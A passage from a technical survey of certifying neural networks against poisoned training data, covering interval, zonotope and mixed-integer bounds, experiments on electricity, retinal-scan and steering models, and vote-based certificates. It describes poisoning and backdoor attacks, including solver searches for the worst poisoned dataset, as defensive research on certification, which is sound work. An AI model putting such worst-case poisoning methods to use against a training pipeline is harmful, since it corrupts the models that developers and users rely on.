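Real training often does the opposite and brings different runs closer together. Take one parameter with the loss ½a(θ − c)², where a is the curvature and c is the best value of θ. The gradient is a(θ − c), so if two runs differ by d before a step, they differ by (1 − αa)d after it. With αa = 0.1, the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step. The gradient interval, however, is a times as wide as the parameter interval, so the box grows by a factor of 1 + αa = 1.1. After 50 steps the two factors are

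$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.1^{50} \approx 117.$$

The bounds widen because the parameter occurs twice in the update, once by itself and once inside the gradient. The interval for x(4 − x) was too wide for the same reason.

AGT starts from a single point, so the box has no width to magnify until poisoning adds some. If poisoning adds a width of p at every step in the quadratic example, the true range levels off at about 10p, because old differences fade as new ones arrive. But the box is about 1,164p wide after 50 steps.

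Lorenz and colleagues also found that interval training starts to diverge when the box first contains the optimum, c. While the whole box lies above c, every gradient in it is positive, so both ends move down towards c. Once c is inside the box, the gradient interval contains both positive and negative values, so the upper end moves up and the lower end moves down for the rest of training.

They conclude that fewer steps and smaller steps both give tighter bounds. For a fixed number of steps, smaller ones do keep the box narrower, but the model also learns less. If training must bring the parameter's distance from the optimum down to 1% of its initial value, larger steps are better:

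| αa | Steps needed | Growth of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 459 | 96-fold |
| 0.1 | 44 | 66-fold |
| 0.5 | 7 | 17-fold |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.6-fold |

Models with many parameters can't fully exploit this, because the steepest direction of the loss limits the learning rate and the shallow directions then need many steps. Even so, it helps explain why Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few epochs to get meaningful guarantees.

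Gradient clipping and weight decay also limit the growth. With clipping at κ, a step can add at most 2ακ to the width, so the growth is eventually linear instead of exponential. Weight decay adds a penalty λθ² to the loss, which multiplies the parameter by 1 − 2αλ at each step. If the program applies this factor directly to the box, the growth factor in the quadratic example falls to 1 − 2αλ + αa. This is the only case in which a box can shrink, and it requires 2λ > a. At 2λ = a, where the growth stops, the penalty already moves the best value of θ halfway to zero.

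### What else a box forgets

AGT's aggregation rules select the worst n examples separately for each parameter. Suppose that altering one example can raise only the first parameter's gradient, and altering another can raise only the second's. An attacker with a budget of one can alter only one of them, but the box includes both changes. In a model with ten parameters, the bounds for a budget of one can therefore include damage that would actually require ten poisoned examples.

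The bounds also widen because the calculation allows the full poisoning budget in every batch. If training makes seven passes through two batches, one flipped label affects seven of the 14 steps, but the calculation allows a flip in all 14.

Finally, a box records no relations between parameters, and this alone can make it grow. Consider linear regression with three features, each pair of which has a correlation of 0.8. With a suitable learning rate and an optimum at zero, a training step is

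$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_1 &\leftarrow 0.5\,\theta_1 - 0.4\,\theta_2 - 0.4\,\theta_3,\\
\theta_2 &\leftarrow 0.5\,\theta_2 - 0.4\,\theta_1 - 0.4\,\theta_3,\\
\theta_3 &\leftarrow 0.5\,\theta_3 - 0.4\,\theta_1 - 0.4\,\theta_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Each step reduces the straight-line distance between any two runs by at least 10%. If each parameter starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the corner (1, −1, −1) moves to (1.3, −0.5, −0.5), and the corresponding corners for the other two parameters also reach 1.3. The smallest box that contains all the results is therefore [−1.3, 1.3] in every direction, which is 30% wider than before, even though the calculation was exact. After ten steps, with a new box drawn around the results each time, the box is 14 times its original width, while the distance between any two real runs has fallen to at most 35% of its original value. A smaller learning rate slows the growth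 per step but does not stop it.

### Zonotopes and shared uncertainty

A zonotope can record relations that a box loses. It describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of error symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Two quantities that contain the same symbol vary together. In the quadratic example with c = 0 and αa = 0.1, let θ = 0.5 + 0.1e. The update is then

$$\theta - 0.1\,\theta = 0.45 + 0.09\,e.$$

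The range correctly narrows from 0.2 to 0.18, while interval arithmetic widens it to 0.22. Zonotopes are also exact for the three-parameter example, because each new parameter is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, applied zonotopes to gradient descent for linear regression when some training features or labels are uncertain. The difficulty is multiplication. If a feature is 1 + 0.1e₁ and a weight is 0.5 + 0.1e₂, their product is

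$$0.5 + 0.05\,e_1 + 0.1\,e_2 + 0.01\,e_1 e_2.$$

The last term is no longer linear. At the next step it multiplies other terms, and the exact expression grows exponentially with the number of steps. Replacing e₁e₂ with a new symbol e₃ keeps the expression linear and is sound, since the product also lies between −1 and 1. But each step then adds new symbols, so the program must regularly merge old symbols into a simpler shape. Both the replacement and the merging lose information. Zhu and colleagues show a case in which the zonotope kept growing during training, although a bounded zonotope containing all the optimal models existed.

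They avoided the divergence by solving directly for a zonotope that a further training step would leave unchanged. Their method splits the weights into a part without uncertainty, a part with the symbols from the data, and a part with the symbols that simplification introduced. The first two parts have closed-form solutions. The third is a box in suitably rotated or stretched coordinates, and its side lengths solve a linear system with one equation per parameter. The resulting zonotope encloses the optimal model for every possible dataset, so it doesn't depend on the starting point, the order of the data or the number of steps. However, it isn't guaranteed to enclose the model from a run that stops before reaching the optimum.

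Zhu and colleagues compared their system, Zorro, with an earlier interval method on data about car fuel consumption and medical insurance charges. They counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrower than 5% of the range of labels for the car data, or 0.8% for the insurance data. When labels were very uncertain, Zorro still certified all predictions as robust, while the interval method failed to certify most of them. Uncertain features create more products of symbols than uncertain labels do, so they gave wider ranges.

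The method covers only linear models with squared error and an optional weight penalty. It is also designed for cases where the analyst knows which records are uncertain, for example because entries are missing, rather than for poisoning. If an attacker can change any n records, the analyst would have to treat every training record as uncertain, because an ordinary zonotope cannot express the condition that at most n have changed.

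### The whole run as one optimisation problem

A choice of n records is easy to express with variables that can only be 0 or 1. In their later AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues use such variables to describe an entire training run exactly, as constraints in a mixed-integer program. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and the others can take any value.

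The first constraints describe the poisoning. Each training example has a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 otherwise. For the bounded attacker and two classes labelled 0 and 1, the constraints are

$$\sum_i s_i \le n, \qquad x_i - \varepsilon s_i \le \tilde x_i \le x_i + \varepsilon s_i, \qquad y_i(1 - s_i) \le \tilde y_i \le y_i(1 - s_i) + s_i.$$

If sᵢ = 0, the features and label must equal the originals. If sᵢ = 1, each feature may move by up to ε and the label may be 0 or 1. Each sᵢ keeps its value throughout training.

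Every step of training then has its own copy of the parameters. Linear layers multiply weights by activations, both of which are now variables, so these constraints are quadratic. Each ReLU unit has the on-off variable described earlier, which also serves as its slope in the backward pass. The hinge loss needs another on-off variable for each example and step to record whether the example still affects the gradient. The rest of the backward pass consists of more products, and the update is a linear constraint that connects one copy of the parameters to the next. Squared error needs no extra on-off variables, but this scheme can't encode cross-entropy exactly because it contains exponentials.

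The solver runs two optimisations for each parameter, one to find its smallest possible final value and one to find its largest. In each, it first ignores the whole-number conditions and replaces the products with simpler bounds, which gives an optimistic limit on what the attacker could achieve. It then splits the problem into cases, such as s₁ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and computes a new limit for each. It drops any case whose limit is no better than an attack it has already found. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of on-off variables.

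The result removes most of the losses of precision described above, because repeated occurrences of a parameter are the same variable, the budget applies to the whole dataset, and relations between parameters carry over from step to step. Some precision is still lost if the final answer is a box, since different attacks may produce the endpoints of its intervals.

Anyone implementing the program should check the formulas as well as the text. Taken literally, the ReLU constraints printed in the AGT paper allow only a pre-activation of zero. In the 2026 paper on exact certification, the expression for Sosnin and colleagues' count of test errors counts correct predictions instead.

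### Linear relaxations, polytopes and windows

Because exact programs are hard to solve, Sosnin and colleagues also tried easier versions that allow every solution the exact programs allow, plus others. The bounds from these easier versions are therefore sound but wider.

One simplification replaces each product by linear limits known as McCormick envelopes. Suppose c = ab, with a in [a_L, a_U] and b in [b_L, b_U]. Since a − a_L and b − b_L are both non-negative, so is their product, and multiplying it out gives

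$$c \;\ge\; a_L b + a\, b_L - a_L b_L.$$

The other three combinations of endpoints give one more lower limit and two upper limits:

$$c \ge a_U b + a\, b_U - a_U b_U, \qquad c \le a_U b + a\, b_L - a_U b_L, \qquad c \le a_L b + a\, b_U - a_L b_U.$$

In the network worked by hand earlier, the output weight v lies in [1, 1.2] and the hidden unit h in [0.3, 0.9], so interval arithmetic bounds vh only to [0.3, 1.08]. At v = 1.1 and h = 0.6, where the true product is 0.66, the envelope limits vh to [0.63, 0.69]. The largest possible error is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths, here 0.2 × 0.6/4 = 0.03. For two factors in [−10, 10] it is 100, reached at the centre, and the envelope is no tighter than interval arithmetic there. The method therefore needs fairly narrow intervals to start with, and Sosnin and colleagues took them from interval arithmetic.

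Another simplification lets the on-off variables take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker can then partially poison many examples, as long as the fractions add up to no more than n. The simplification also lets a ReLU unit or a hinge loss be partly on.

Applying both simplifications gives a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. But this program may be much larger than the exact one, because every product of a weight and an activation needs its own variable for every example. For a network with three layers of 100 units, batches of 1,000 and 100 steps, the growth rates that Sosnin and colleagues give suggest roughly 33 million continuous variables for the exact program and three billion for the linear one, ignoring constant factors and the data itself.

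The final region need not be a box. If the solver maximises weighted sums of the parameters as well as the parameters themselves, each maximum adds a flat face, and together the faces form a polytope:

$$\{\theta : A\theta \le c\}.$$

In the earlier case where the only reachable pairs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding the constraint θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 1 excludes the unreachable corner (1, 1). For a linear classifier, the most useful direction to bound is the feature vector of the test input, because the model's score is the sum of the parameters weighted by those features. One optimisation in that direction shows whether poisoning can change the prediction. Sosnin and colleagues describe the polytope version but report experiments only with boxes.

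They also divide long runs into windows. The solver handles a few steps as one program, encloses the resulting parameters in a box, and starts the next window from there. Each program keeps all relations between the steps in its window, but these are lost when the window ends, and the attacker must get a new budget for the next one. Windows can overlap so that each program includes some earlier steps, but those in the published test did not. They leave bounding each example's gradient with a separate small program to future work. This would tighten the gradient limits, but the box still couldn't shrink, because the update would remain an interval subtraction.

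### A test with a known answer

Sosnin and colleagues compared all these versions on the half-moons case described earlier, with 128 points, ten parameters and one label flip. The model was a support vector machine, here a linear classifier with hinge loss, on polynomial features. Training ran for 14 steps (seven epochs in batches of 64) with a learning rate of 5. The exact program for the full run needs 896 on-off variables for the hinge losses, one for each example in each batch, and another 128 for the choice of which label to flip.

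Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 339.7 over the ten parameters. The table gives the total width for the optimisation methods, with the running time in seconds in brackets. The last row shows the results of treating the run as a single program.

| Steps per window | Linear program | Products exact, switches relaxed | Switches exact, products relaxed | Exact program |
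|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Retraining with every possible flip confirmed that the exact width is 15.3, so more than 95% of the width from interval arithmetic was an artefact.

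Solving each step exactly but returning to a box afterward (the single-step row) reduced the width from 339.7 to 198.5. This removed the looseness within a step, including the looseness caused by repeated occurrences of each parameter. The larger reduction, from 198.5 to 15.3, came from keeping track of the relations between steps and limiting the attacker to one flip for the whole run.

Keeping the switches exact tightened the bounds far more than keeping the products exact. For the full run, relaxing only the products raised the width from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing only the switches raised it to 201.9, probably because a relaxed switch can leave the hinge loss partly on, which makes even a clean example's gradient uncertain. Solving the products exactly while relaxing the switches took more than nine hours and gave bounds only a little tighter than those from the linear program, which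 took under three minutes.

Surprisingly, with five steps per window, the exact method took about 15 hours, compared with 54 minutes for the full run, and gave a box more than three times as wide. One probable reason is that the full program starts from a known point, whereas later windows start from wide boxes that leave many more switches undecided. The solver also stopped any optimisation that reached one hour and returned a valid but looser bound. This must have happened in some of the windows, because with three-step windows the exact program gave a wider box than its relaxation did. It can't have happened in the full exact run, which took less than an hour altogether.

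For one flip, retraining 128 models would have given the same answer with much less computation. Five flips would require trying about 265 million combinations. The test therefore measures the looseness of the faster methods well, but it provides little evidence of how the exact program performs when enumeration is impossible.

### FullCert and MIBP-Cert

Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert against an attacker who could shift every training example and the test input by up to the same small amount. A model trained from scratch had a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons (half-moons) with shifts of up to 0.001, and 60% on telling MNIST 1s from 7s with shifts of up to 0.0001. Guessing would give about 50% on both. Certified accuracy was higher when the model was first trained normally on 100 clean examples. The analysis of widths would suggest this, because the certified part of training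 then had less left to do.

Lorenz and colleagues first released their next method as BiCert and later renamed it MIBP-Cert. It encodes one training step, including the update, as an exact mixed-integer program and then encloses the new parameters in a box. A model with m parameters requires 2m optimisations per step. Because the old parameter and its gradient appear in the same program, the box can shrink. In the quadratic example, it would shrink by the correct factor of 0.9.

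Their worked example shows the gain in the forward pass alone. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 2]. One ReLU unit computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is the second unit minus the first. FullCert bounds the units separately, by [0, 4] and [0, 2], so it bounds the output by [−4, 2]. The exact program gives [−4, 0]. The output can't be positive, because it equals −2x₂ when the second unit is on and −(x₁ + x₂) when it is off.

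On Two-Moons, with a network of 102 parameters and no change to the test inputs, Lorenz and colleagues compared MIBP-Cert with FullCert and with AGT set to allow changes to every example. For shifts of up to 0.0001 or 0.001, all three had certified accuracies within 0.6 percentage points of one another. For shifts of up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert reached 81.4%, FullCert 71.5% and AGT 69.0%. MIBP-Cert's extra precision made it slower. It took about 19 seconds per epoch with shifts of up to 0.0001 and longer with larger shifts, while the others took a few hundredths of a second at most.

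The gains over FullCert were similar on small tables of measurements. Certified accuracy rose from 76% to 92% for distinguishing two species of iris with shifts of 0.2, and from 83% to 94% for diagnosing breast cancer with shifts of 0.001. With all three iris species, the gain was only four points, which is one flower in a test set of 25.

The exact step also handles unusual threat models. Using data from a survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues allowed for respondents having overstated their mental health by one grade. They certified that such errors in the training data could not change the predictions for 91.5% of test cases. However, the model predicted how often people visited a doctor with only 56.3% accuracy.

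The running time limits the method to small models. An epoch took 0.75 seconds for a model with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. During the first two steps, the solver explored four branches for batches of 10 and shifts of 0.01, but 174,552 for batches of 100 and shifts of 0.1.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that exact steps also prevent divergence when the loss is convex, because every model in the box moves towards the optimum. Each step does move the models that way, but the new box drawn around them can still be larger than the old one. In the three-parameter regression above, the loss is convex and every step is exact, yet the box grows by 30% with each step. Lorenz and colleagues saw no divergence in practice, but their Two-Moons runs typically lasted only five to ten epochs, with one step per epoch. The single-step result in the half-moons test, which used essentially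 the same scheme, was 13 times as wide as the true box.

In the later AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues describe the work of Lorenz and colleagues as similar in method but narrower, and name three differences. First, AGT covers attackers who alter, remove or replace only a few examples, whereas FullCert and BiCert let the attacker make small changes to every example. Second, AGT's exact version covers many training steps in one program, rather than a single step. Third, AGT allows regions other than boxes. The first difference is weaker for the current version of MIBP-Cert, which can also limit the number of altered examples if training uses the full batch. The second matters most for tightness. Lorenz and colleagues also considered linking the steps but judged it computationally infeasible, and Sosnin and colleagues have shown it to be possible only for very small models.

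### Finding the worst attack and proving it

The February 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues also puts the final test into the same program. The solver looks for the dataset that causes the most test errors, rather than bounding the parameters and then checking predictions over a box, so impossible combinations of parameters don't affect the result.

An unfinished run is also useful. Any solution the solver finds is a real poisoned dataset, so the errors that dataset causes are a lower limit on the worst case. The solver's optimistic bound is an upper limit, and therefore a certificate. Both limits hold even if time runs out, and if they meet, the dataset found is provably the worst possible attack.

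How quickly they meet depends on the limits L and U that the program needs for every switch. If a ReLU's input is known to lie in [−1, 1], the relaxed program allows an output of at most 0.5 when the input is 0. With limits of −100 and 100, it allows 50, although the true output is 0 in both cases. Sosnin and colleagues therefore tightened the limits on the test scores before the main run. They introduced one artificial input that can lie anywhere in a region containing all the test inputs, so two hard optimisations provided limits for the whole test set, instead of two for each test input.

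For substitution attacks, allowing each training example to be replaced by anything in a large region gives even the clean examples loose bounds. The improved program keeps the clean examples separate, adds n artificial ones, and uses switches to select which examples' gradients enter each update.

On 80 irises with eight substitutions, these changes lowered the upper limit faster but hardly helped the solver find better attacks. A local search helped it find them by swapping a few poisoned examples for clean ones, retraining many candidate models at once on a graphics processor, and passing any improvement to the solver. Together, the changes greatly reduced the time needed to prove that an attack was optimal.

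The method is limited to very small problems. On 100 half-moons points with nine features, the solver proved optimality within an hour only for up to five label flips. For up to about four flips, the local search can sometimes settle the question without the solver by trying every combination, of which there are 3.9 million for exactly four flips out of 100. The solver's proof at five flips therefore goes only slightly beyond brute force. For six or more flips, its certificates were valid but not exact.

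Existing incomplete methods, including AGT with intervals, certified no test predictions in any of these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which each poisoned example has more influence. The experiments used only models with a single linear layer, so they do not show whether an exact analysis of training is feasible for even a small neural network.

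## How strong the guarantees are in published experiments

Exact analysis works only for very small models, so the evidence about larger ones comes from AGT with interval arithmetic. In the first AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues tried it on three practical tasks: predicting household electricity use, detecting disease in retinal scans and steering a car. In a fourth experiment, on MNIST digits, they compared AGT with other certificates. They plotted most of the bounds without printing the values, so the clearest findings are trends and a few thresholds.

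### Electricity use

The electricity data has 2,049,280 rows with 11 features each. The standard model was a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. Sosnin and colleagues trained all 651 parameters with squared error in one pass through the data, in batches of 10,000. That is about 205 updates, or slightly fewer if the row count includes the test set. After each update, they computed the lowest and highest mean squared error that any model in the box could have on the test set.

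The range between the two bounds widened as the number of poisoned rows n, the feature limit ε or the label limit ν increased. Sosnin and colleagues note in the later AGT paper that the bounds were still informative at n = 10,000, when the attacker may alter every row. This is possible because each alteration has to stay within ε and ν, and small changes to every row can do less harm than large changes to a few. For example, an attacker who raises every label by 0.01 mostly teaches the model to predict values that are 0.01 too high.

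The experiments on training settings used a fixed attacker with n = 100, ε = 0.01 and ν = 0. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds, because each extra unit adds another uncertain term to the output and each extra layer adds another multiplication of intervals by intervals. The looser bounds don't show that larger networks are easier to poison, since a bound can loosen while the real damage stays the same.

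Larger batches gave tighter bounds. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the same 100 poisoned rows make up a smaller share of a larger batch. That share ranged from the whole batch at a batch size of 100 to 1% at 10,000. Larger batches probably also tightened the bounds by reducing the number of updates, since the box widens at every update. One pass through the data takes about 20,500 updates with batches of 100, compared with 205 with batches of 10,000. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

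Within the range 0.005 to 0.02, higher learning rates made the model learn faster but also made the bounds worsen faster. A developer who wants the lowest certified error may therefore have to stop training well before the ordinary error stops falling.

The strict guarantee for n = 100 covers 100 poisoned rows in the whole dataset, or about one row in 20,000. It covers many more if the attacker can't predict the order of the data. If 10,000 poisoned rows (half a percent of the data) are scattered at random, the probability that any batch contains more than 100 of them is below one in a million. This uses the same kind of calculation as the earlier case with 60,000 examples.

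### Retinal scans

The second dataset, OCTMNIST, contains 97,477 small scans of the retina in four classes, one normal and three diseased. Sosnin and colleagues reduced the task to telling normal scans from diseased ones. Their network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by a dense layer of 100 units, each receiving every output of the previous layer.

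The researchers first trained the network without the rarest disease class, drusen, using a method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. They then froze the convolutional layers and fine-tuned the dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans that mixed earlier images with drusen images. The attacker could tamper only with the drusen images, as might happen when a hospital adds cases from a new, less trusted source.

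In this experiment, fine-tuning on the suspect data is guaranteed to improve the model's accuracy on the test set as long as certified accuracy is higher than the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If certified accuracy is lower, the developer has no such guarantee and might prefer to keep the old model.

When the attacker could only flip labels, the bound fell to this threshold at about 600 flips per batch, which is 10% of the batch and the largest attack in the plots. When the attacker could only change pixels, by up to 0.02, about 500 altered images were enough. The bound fell faster when the attacker could supply arbitrary images and labels.

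The first AGT paper gives two different figures for the share of each batch that was new data. In the main text, Sosnin and colleagues say 50%, or 3,000 drusen images, so 600 flips would mislabel 20% of them. In the appendix on experimental details, they say 30% for both fine-tuning experiments, which would be 1,800 images, so 600 flips would mislabel a third. The 50% figure is more likely to be right for the scans, because the researchers repeat it when describing a simulated attack and in the later paper.

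Either way, the guarantee for the whole dataset is weaker than "20% of the new class" suggests. The later paper reports 7,754 drusen images, and the strict limit is 600 flips among all of them, or 7.7%.

#### Which direction of κ helps?

Against arbitrary new data, AGT needs gradient clipping, and the experiment also varied the clipping level κ. In both papers, Sosnin and colleagues write that increasing κ raises certified accuracy at the cost of ordinary accuracy. This looks like a slip, because their own theorem implies the opposite. Under the substitution rule, the interval for the average gradient has width

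$$\bar g_U - \bar g_L = \frac{1}{b}\Big(2n\kappa + \mathrm{top}_{\,b-n}\{g_{U,i}\} - \mathrm{bot}_{\,b-n}\{g_{L,i}\}\Big).$$

The first term grows in proportion to κ. The difference between the other two terms can't shrink as κ rises, because training clips those gradients less. So a larger κ never produces a narrower box after the next update, if the starting box is the same. With n = 600 and b = 6,000, the first term alone is 0.2κ.

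A smaller κ restricts the attacker more but also slows the learning of the new class, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Decreasing κ therefore produces the trade-off that Sosnin and colleagues describe. If κ is so small that the model hardly learns, increasing it might raise certified accuracy, but ordinary accuracy would rise too.

#### Backdoors

In the backdoor test, the attacker could change pixels in both the training and test images by up to the same ε. Without any poisoned training data, ε = 0.009 was enough to bring certified accuracy below 50%, a guarantee of little use on a task with two classes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is a change of about two brightness levels out of 256.

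Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to altered inputs. The result doesn't prove this, since a certificate can fail when no attack exists, and they add that a tighter verification method at test time could give stronger guarantees. But the test shows how hard backdoor certificates are to obtain in practice, because they have to cover altered inputs and poisoned weights together, and here the altered inputs alone had used up most of the margin.

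### Steering angles

For the driving task, Sosnin and colleagues used PilotNet, a network from 2016 that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. They trained it on five videos from a public dataset and then fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth, which has difficult lighting. The dataset has 31,573 images, each represented by 39,600 numbers. Each batch contained 10,000 images, and the attacker could shift up to n of the recorded angles by up to ν.

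Fine-tuning lowered the error on the new video. The upper limit on that error rose with n, at a rate that depended strongly on ν. The paper illustrates the effect on individual predictions by drawing the range of possible steering angles on sample images for n = 300 and ν = 0.01.

This attacker is very weak. Shifting 300 labels out of 10,000 by 0.01 changes the average label in a batch by at most 0.0003. If the angles are in radians, each shift is about 0.6 degrees. This threat model fits a slightly miscalibrated sensor better than sabotage, because a saboteur would want to change a few angles by a large amount.

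### What simulated attacks achieved

A bound can be loose, so it is useful to compare it with the damage that real attacks do. For any attack that stays within the threat model,

$$\text{damage from this attack} \;\le\; \text{worst possible damage} \;\le\; \text{AGT's bound}.$$

A gap between the outer two quantities may mean that the attack is weak, the bound is loose, or both. Sosnin and colleagues ran three kinds of attack, and none came close to the bound.

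The first was the attack on the electricity model described earlier, in which the boxes extended well beyond the poisoned runs. It altered 2,000 rows per batch and searched for the most effective change to each one by projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that increase the attack's objective and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

AGT renews the attacker's budget for each batch, but that can't explain the gap in this comparison, because training used each row only once and the attack altered as many rows as the budget allowed in every batch, about 410,000 in total. The gap must come from AGT's other approximations or from weaknesses in the attack, which chose its rows at random and considered only one batch at a time.

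The second attack was meant to stop the electricity model from learning one particular example. The attacker replaced rows in each batch with copies of that example's features, each with a random label. AGT used clipping with κ = 0.05 because the new rows could contain any values. To test the other end of the range, Sosnin and colleagues also inserted copies with the correct label, which made the model fit the example faster than usual. The error on the example stayed between AGT's limits throughout training but didn't come near either one.

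This attack was probably far from the strongest possible. Random labels pull the prediction in different directions, so their effects partly cancel. Giving every copy the same wrong label would have pushed the model consistently in one direction and might have narrowed the gap.

The third attack relabelled randomly chosen drusen scans as healthy. This could also plausibly happen by accident, because the people who label scans may overlook a rare disease. Accuracy dropped significantly but remained above the certified limit. The attack was better directed than the one with random labels because it gave every chosen scan the same false label, but it did not target the scans whose labels mattered most.

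In the half-moons test, where the exact answer is available, looseness in the interval calculation accounted for over 95% of the box's width. That test used only 128 examples and a high learning rate, so the figure doesn't carry over to these experiments, but it suggests that stronger attacks alone wouldn't close the gap between the attacks and the guarantees.

For small linear models, the gap between the damage from an attack and the bound can disappear. In a February 2026 paper, Sosnin and colleagues applied their exact method to a linear model that predicts disease progression, using the records of 320 diabetes patients with ten features each. The attacker could change 50 of the labels by up to 0.5 and aimed to maximize the total training loss over the run. The solver found the worst such dataset, so for this threat model the damage from the attack equals the bound. The model trained on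 that dataset never settled, and its loss swung up and down from one update to the next.

### Running time

In the timings given earlier, AGT took less than twice as long as ordinary training on only two of the four tasks, although the estimate in both AGT papers is that it takes less than twice as long. It multiplied the time per update by 1.3 on the driving data, 1.5 on MNIST, 2.1 on the electricity data and 9.6 on the retinal scans.

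The papers do not explain the slowdown on the scans. A likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning needs only the total gradient of the batch, whereas AGT needs limits on every weight's gradient for each of the 6,000 images. The driving experiment also needs these limits, but an ordinary update there already took 42 seconds, presumably because the images are much larger, so the extra 11 seconds were a smaller proportional increase.

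The bounds add little computing time in absolute terms. On a server with two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors, the whole electricity run would take about 50 seconds with bounds and 25 without. Even on the scans, where the relative slowdown is larger, the computation takes about half a minute at most. These timings are for one attacker, and a developer who wants certificates for several values of n needs separate bounds for each.

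### Large batches, few updates, frozen layers

The settings of the three experiments have a lot in common.

| | Electricity | Retinal scans | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers trained | All | Dense layers only | Dense layers only |
| Batch size | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Updates | About 205 | 4 to 34 | At most 22 |
| Equivalent full-size steps | About 19 | 1.3 to 1.8 | At most 1.4 |

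Sosnin and colleagues don't state the number of updates, so these figures are calculated from the dataset and batch sizes. The ranges for the two fine-tuning experiments are wide because the number of updates depends on whether one pass covers all the images or only the new ones.

The last row shows how short the runs really were. The learning rate at update t was α/(1 + ηt), with η equal to 0.2 for electricity, 5 for the scans and 10 for steering. The decay presumably applied at every update, because otherwise it would have had no effect on the electricity run, which lasted only one epoch. Adding up the learning rates over T updates and dividing by the initial rate gives

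$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{1}{1 + \eta t},$$

the number of steps at the initial rate that would move the parameters equally far if the gradients stayed the same. For the scans and the steering angles, the whole of fine-tuning amounts to less than two such steps. The uncertainty about the number of updates hardly matters, because the later ones are so small.

This decay keeps the boxes much narrower. In the earlier example of one parameter with a quadratic loss, a full-size step widens the box by 10%, so 205 steps at a constant learning rate would widen an initial box about 300 million-fold. With decay at η = 0.2, they widen it only 6.6-fold. The decay also slows learning. After 205 steps, the parameter still has 14% of its initial distance to the optimum left, whereas the constant rate would have removed practically all of it.

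Freezing layers also helps, because the weights of a frozen layer are known numbers. A clean image therefore reaches the dense layers as exact values, and uncertainty can build up only from there. But freezing also means that the certificates for scans and steering don't cover poison in the data used for the first stage of training.

These settings are fairly close to ordinary practice for a developer who fine-tunes the last layers of a trusted model on a few thousand new examples. Someone who trains a deep network from scratch over many epochs would have to change the training procedure so much that the model might no longer be worth certifying.

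### Larger datasets and work from 2026

*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), by the same researchers, applies AGT to privacy and uses larger datasets. The largest, used to predict credit-card defaults, has 5,531,451 rows and 188 features, and training makes one pass through it. The longest run uses 40,000 film reviews for 50 epochs, with GPT-2 frozen and batches of 20,000. This gives 100 updates, but with η = 2 they add up to only about 3.3 full-size steps.

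These privacy experiments also give indirect evidence about poisoning, because the noise needed to make a prediction private depends on how many arbitrary substitutions can be made in the training data without changing that prediction. In the later AGT paper, Sosnin and colleagues report results for synthetic clusters of points, retinal scans and film reviews. With AGT's bounds, private predictions stayed almost as accurate as predictions without noise at privacy levels λ up to ten times smaller than the usual method needs. The gain was largest for the well-separated clusters and the large set of reviews.

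Such gains require certificates for more than one or two substitutions. With pure differential privacy at λ = 1, AGT's bound reduces the chance of a wrong yes-or-no answer only if the prediction is certified to stay the same after at least 13 substitutions. On half-moons data, Sosnin and colleagues found no benefit along the boundary between the classes, where a single substitution may change the answer. Further from the boundary, the bound on sensitivity fell by several orders of magnitude. An average over all predictions can therefore hide a large difference between points near the boundary and points far from it.

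Work from 2026 has not extended the poisoning experiments to larger networks. Experiments with the exact method from February use only models with a single linear layer. Of the two later papers described above, one uses AGT to protect privacy and the other uses it to predict performance on new data. In the privacy paper, Ghitu and Wicker concede that their bounds apply to fewer models than other private learning methods do.

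They also propose a way to handle larger datasets, which is to train on a random subset of the records and run AGT only on that. Each person's record then has a good chance of playing no part at all, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. If the subset contains a tenth of the records and the method gives λ = 1 for the subset, the guarantee for the full dataset is

$$\ln\!\big(1 + 0.1\,(e^{1} - 1)\big) \approx 0.16.$$

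This doesn't carry over to poisoning certificates, which have to hold for every permitted attack on the subset that training actually uses.

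## Other ways to certify a model against poisoned data

AGT follows a training run update by update, and most of the looseness in its bounds builds up over those updates. Other certificates avoid this, either by changing the learning algorithm so that one training example can affect only a small part of the result, or by covering only models simple enough to analyse directly.

### Voting among separately trained models

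Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each part and let the models vote. Every example belongs to exactly one part, so an attacker who inserts or deletes an example can change at most one vote. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class c, that class still wins after any ρ insertions or deletions, where

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

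Dividing by two is necessary because changing one vote can both lower the winner's count by one and raise a rival's by one. The term 𝟙 accounts for ties, which go to the lower-numbered class.

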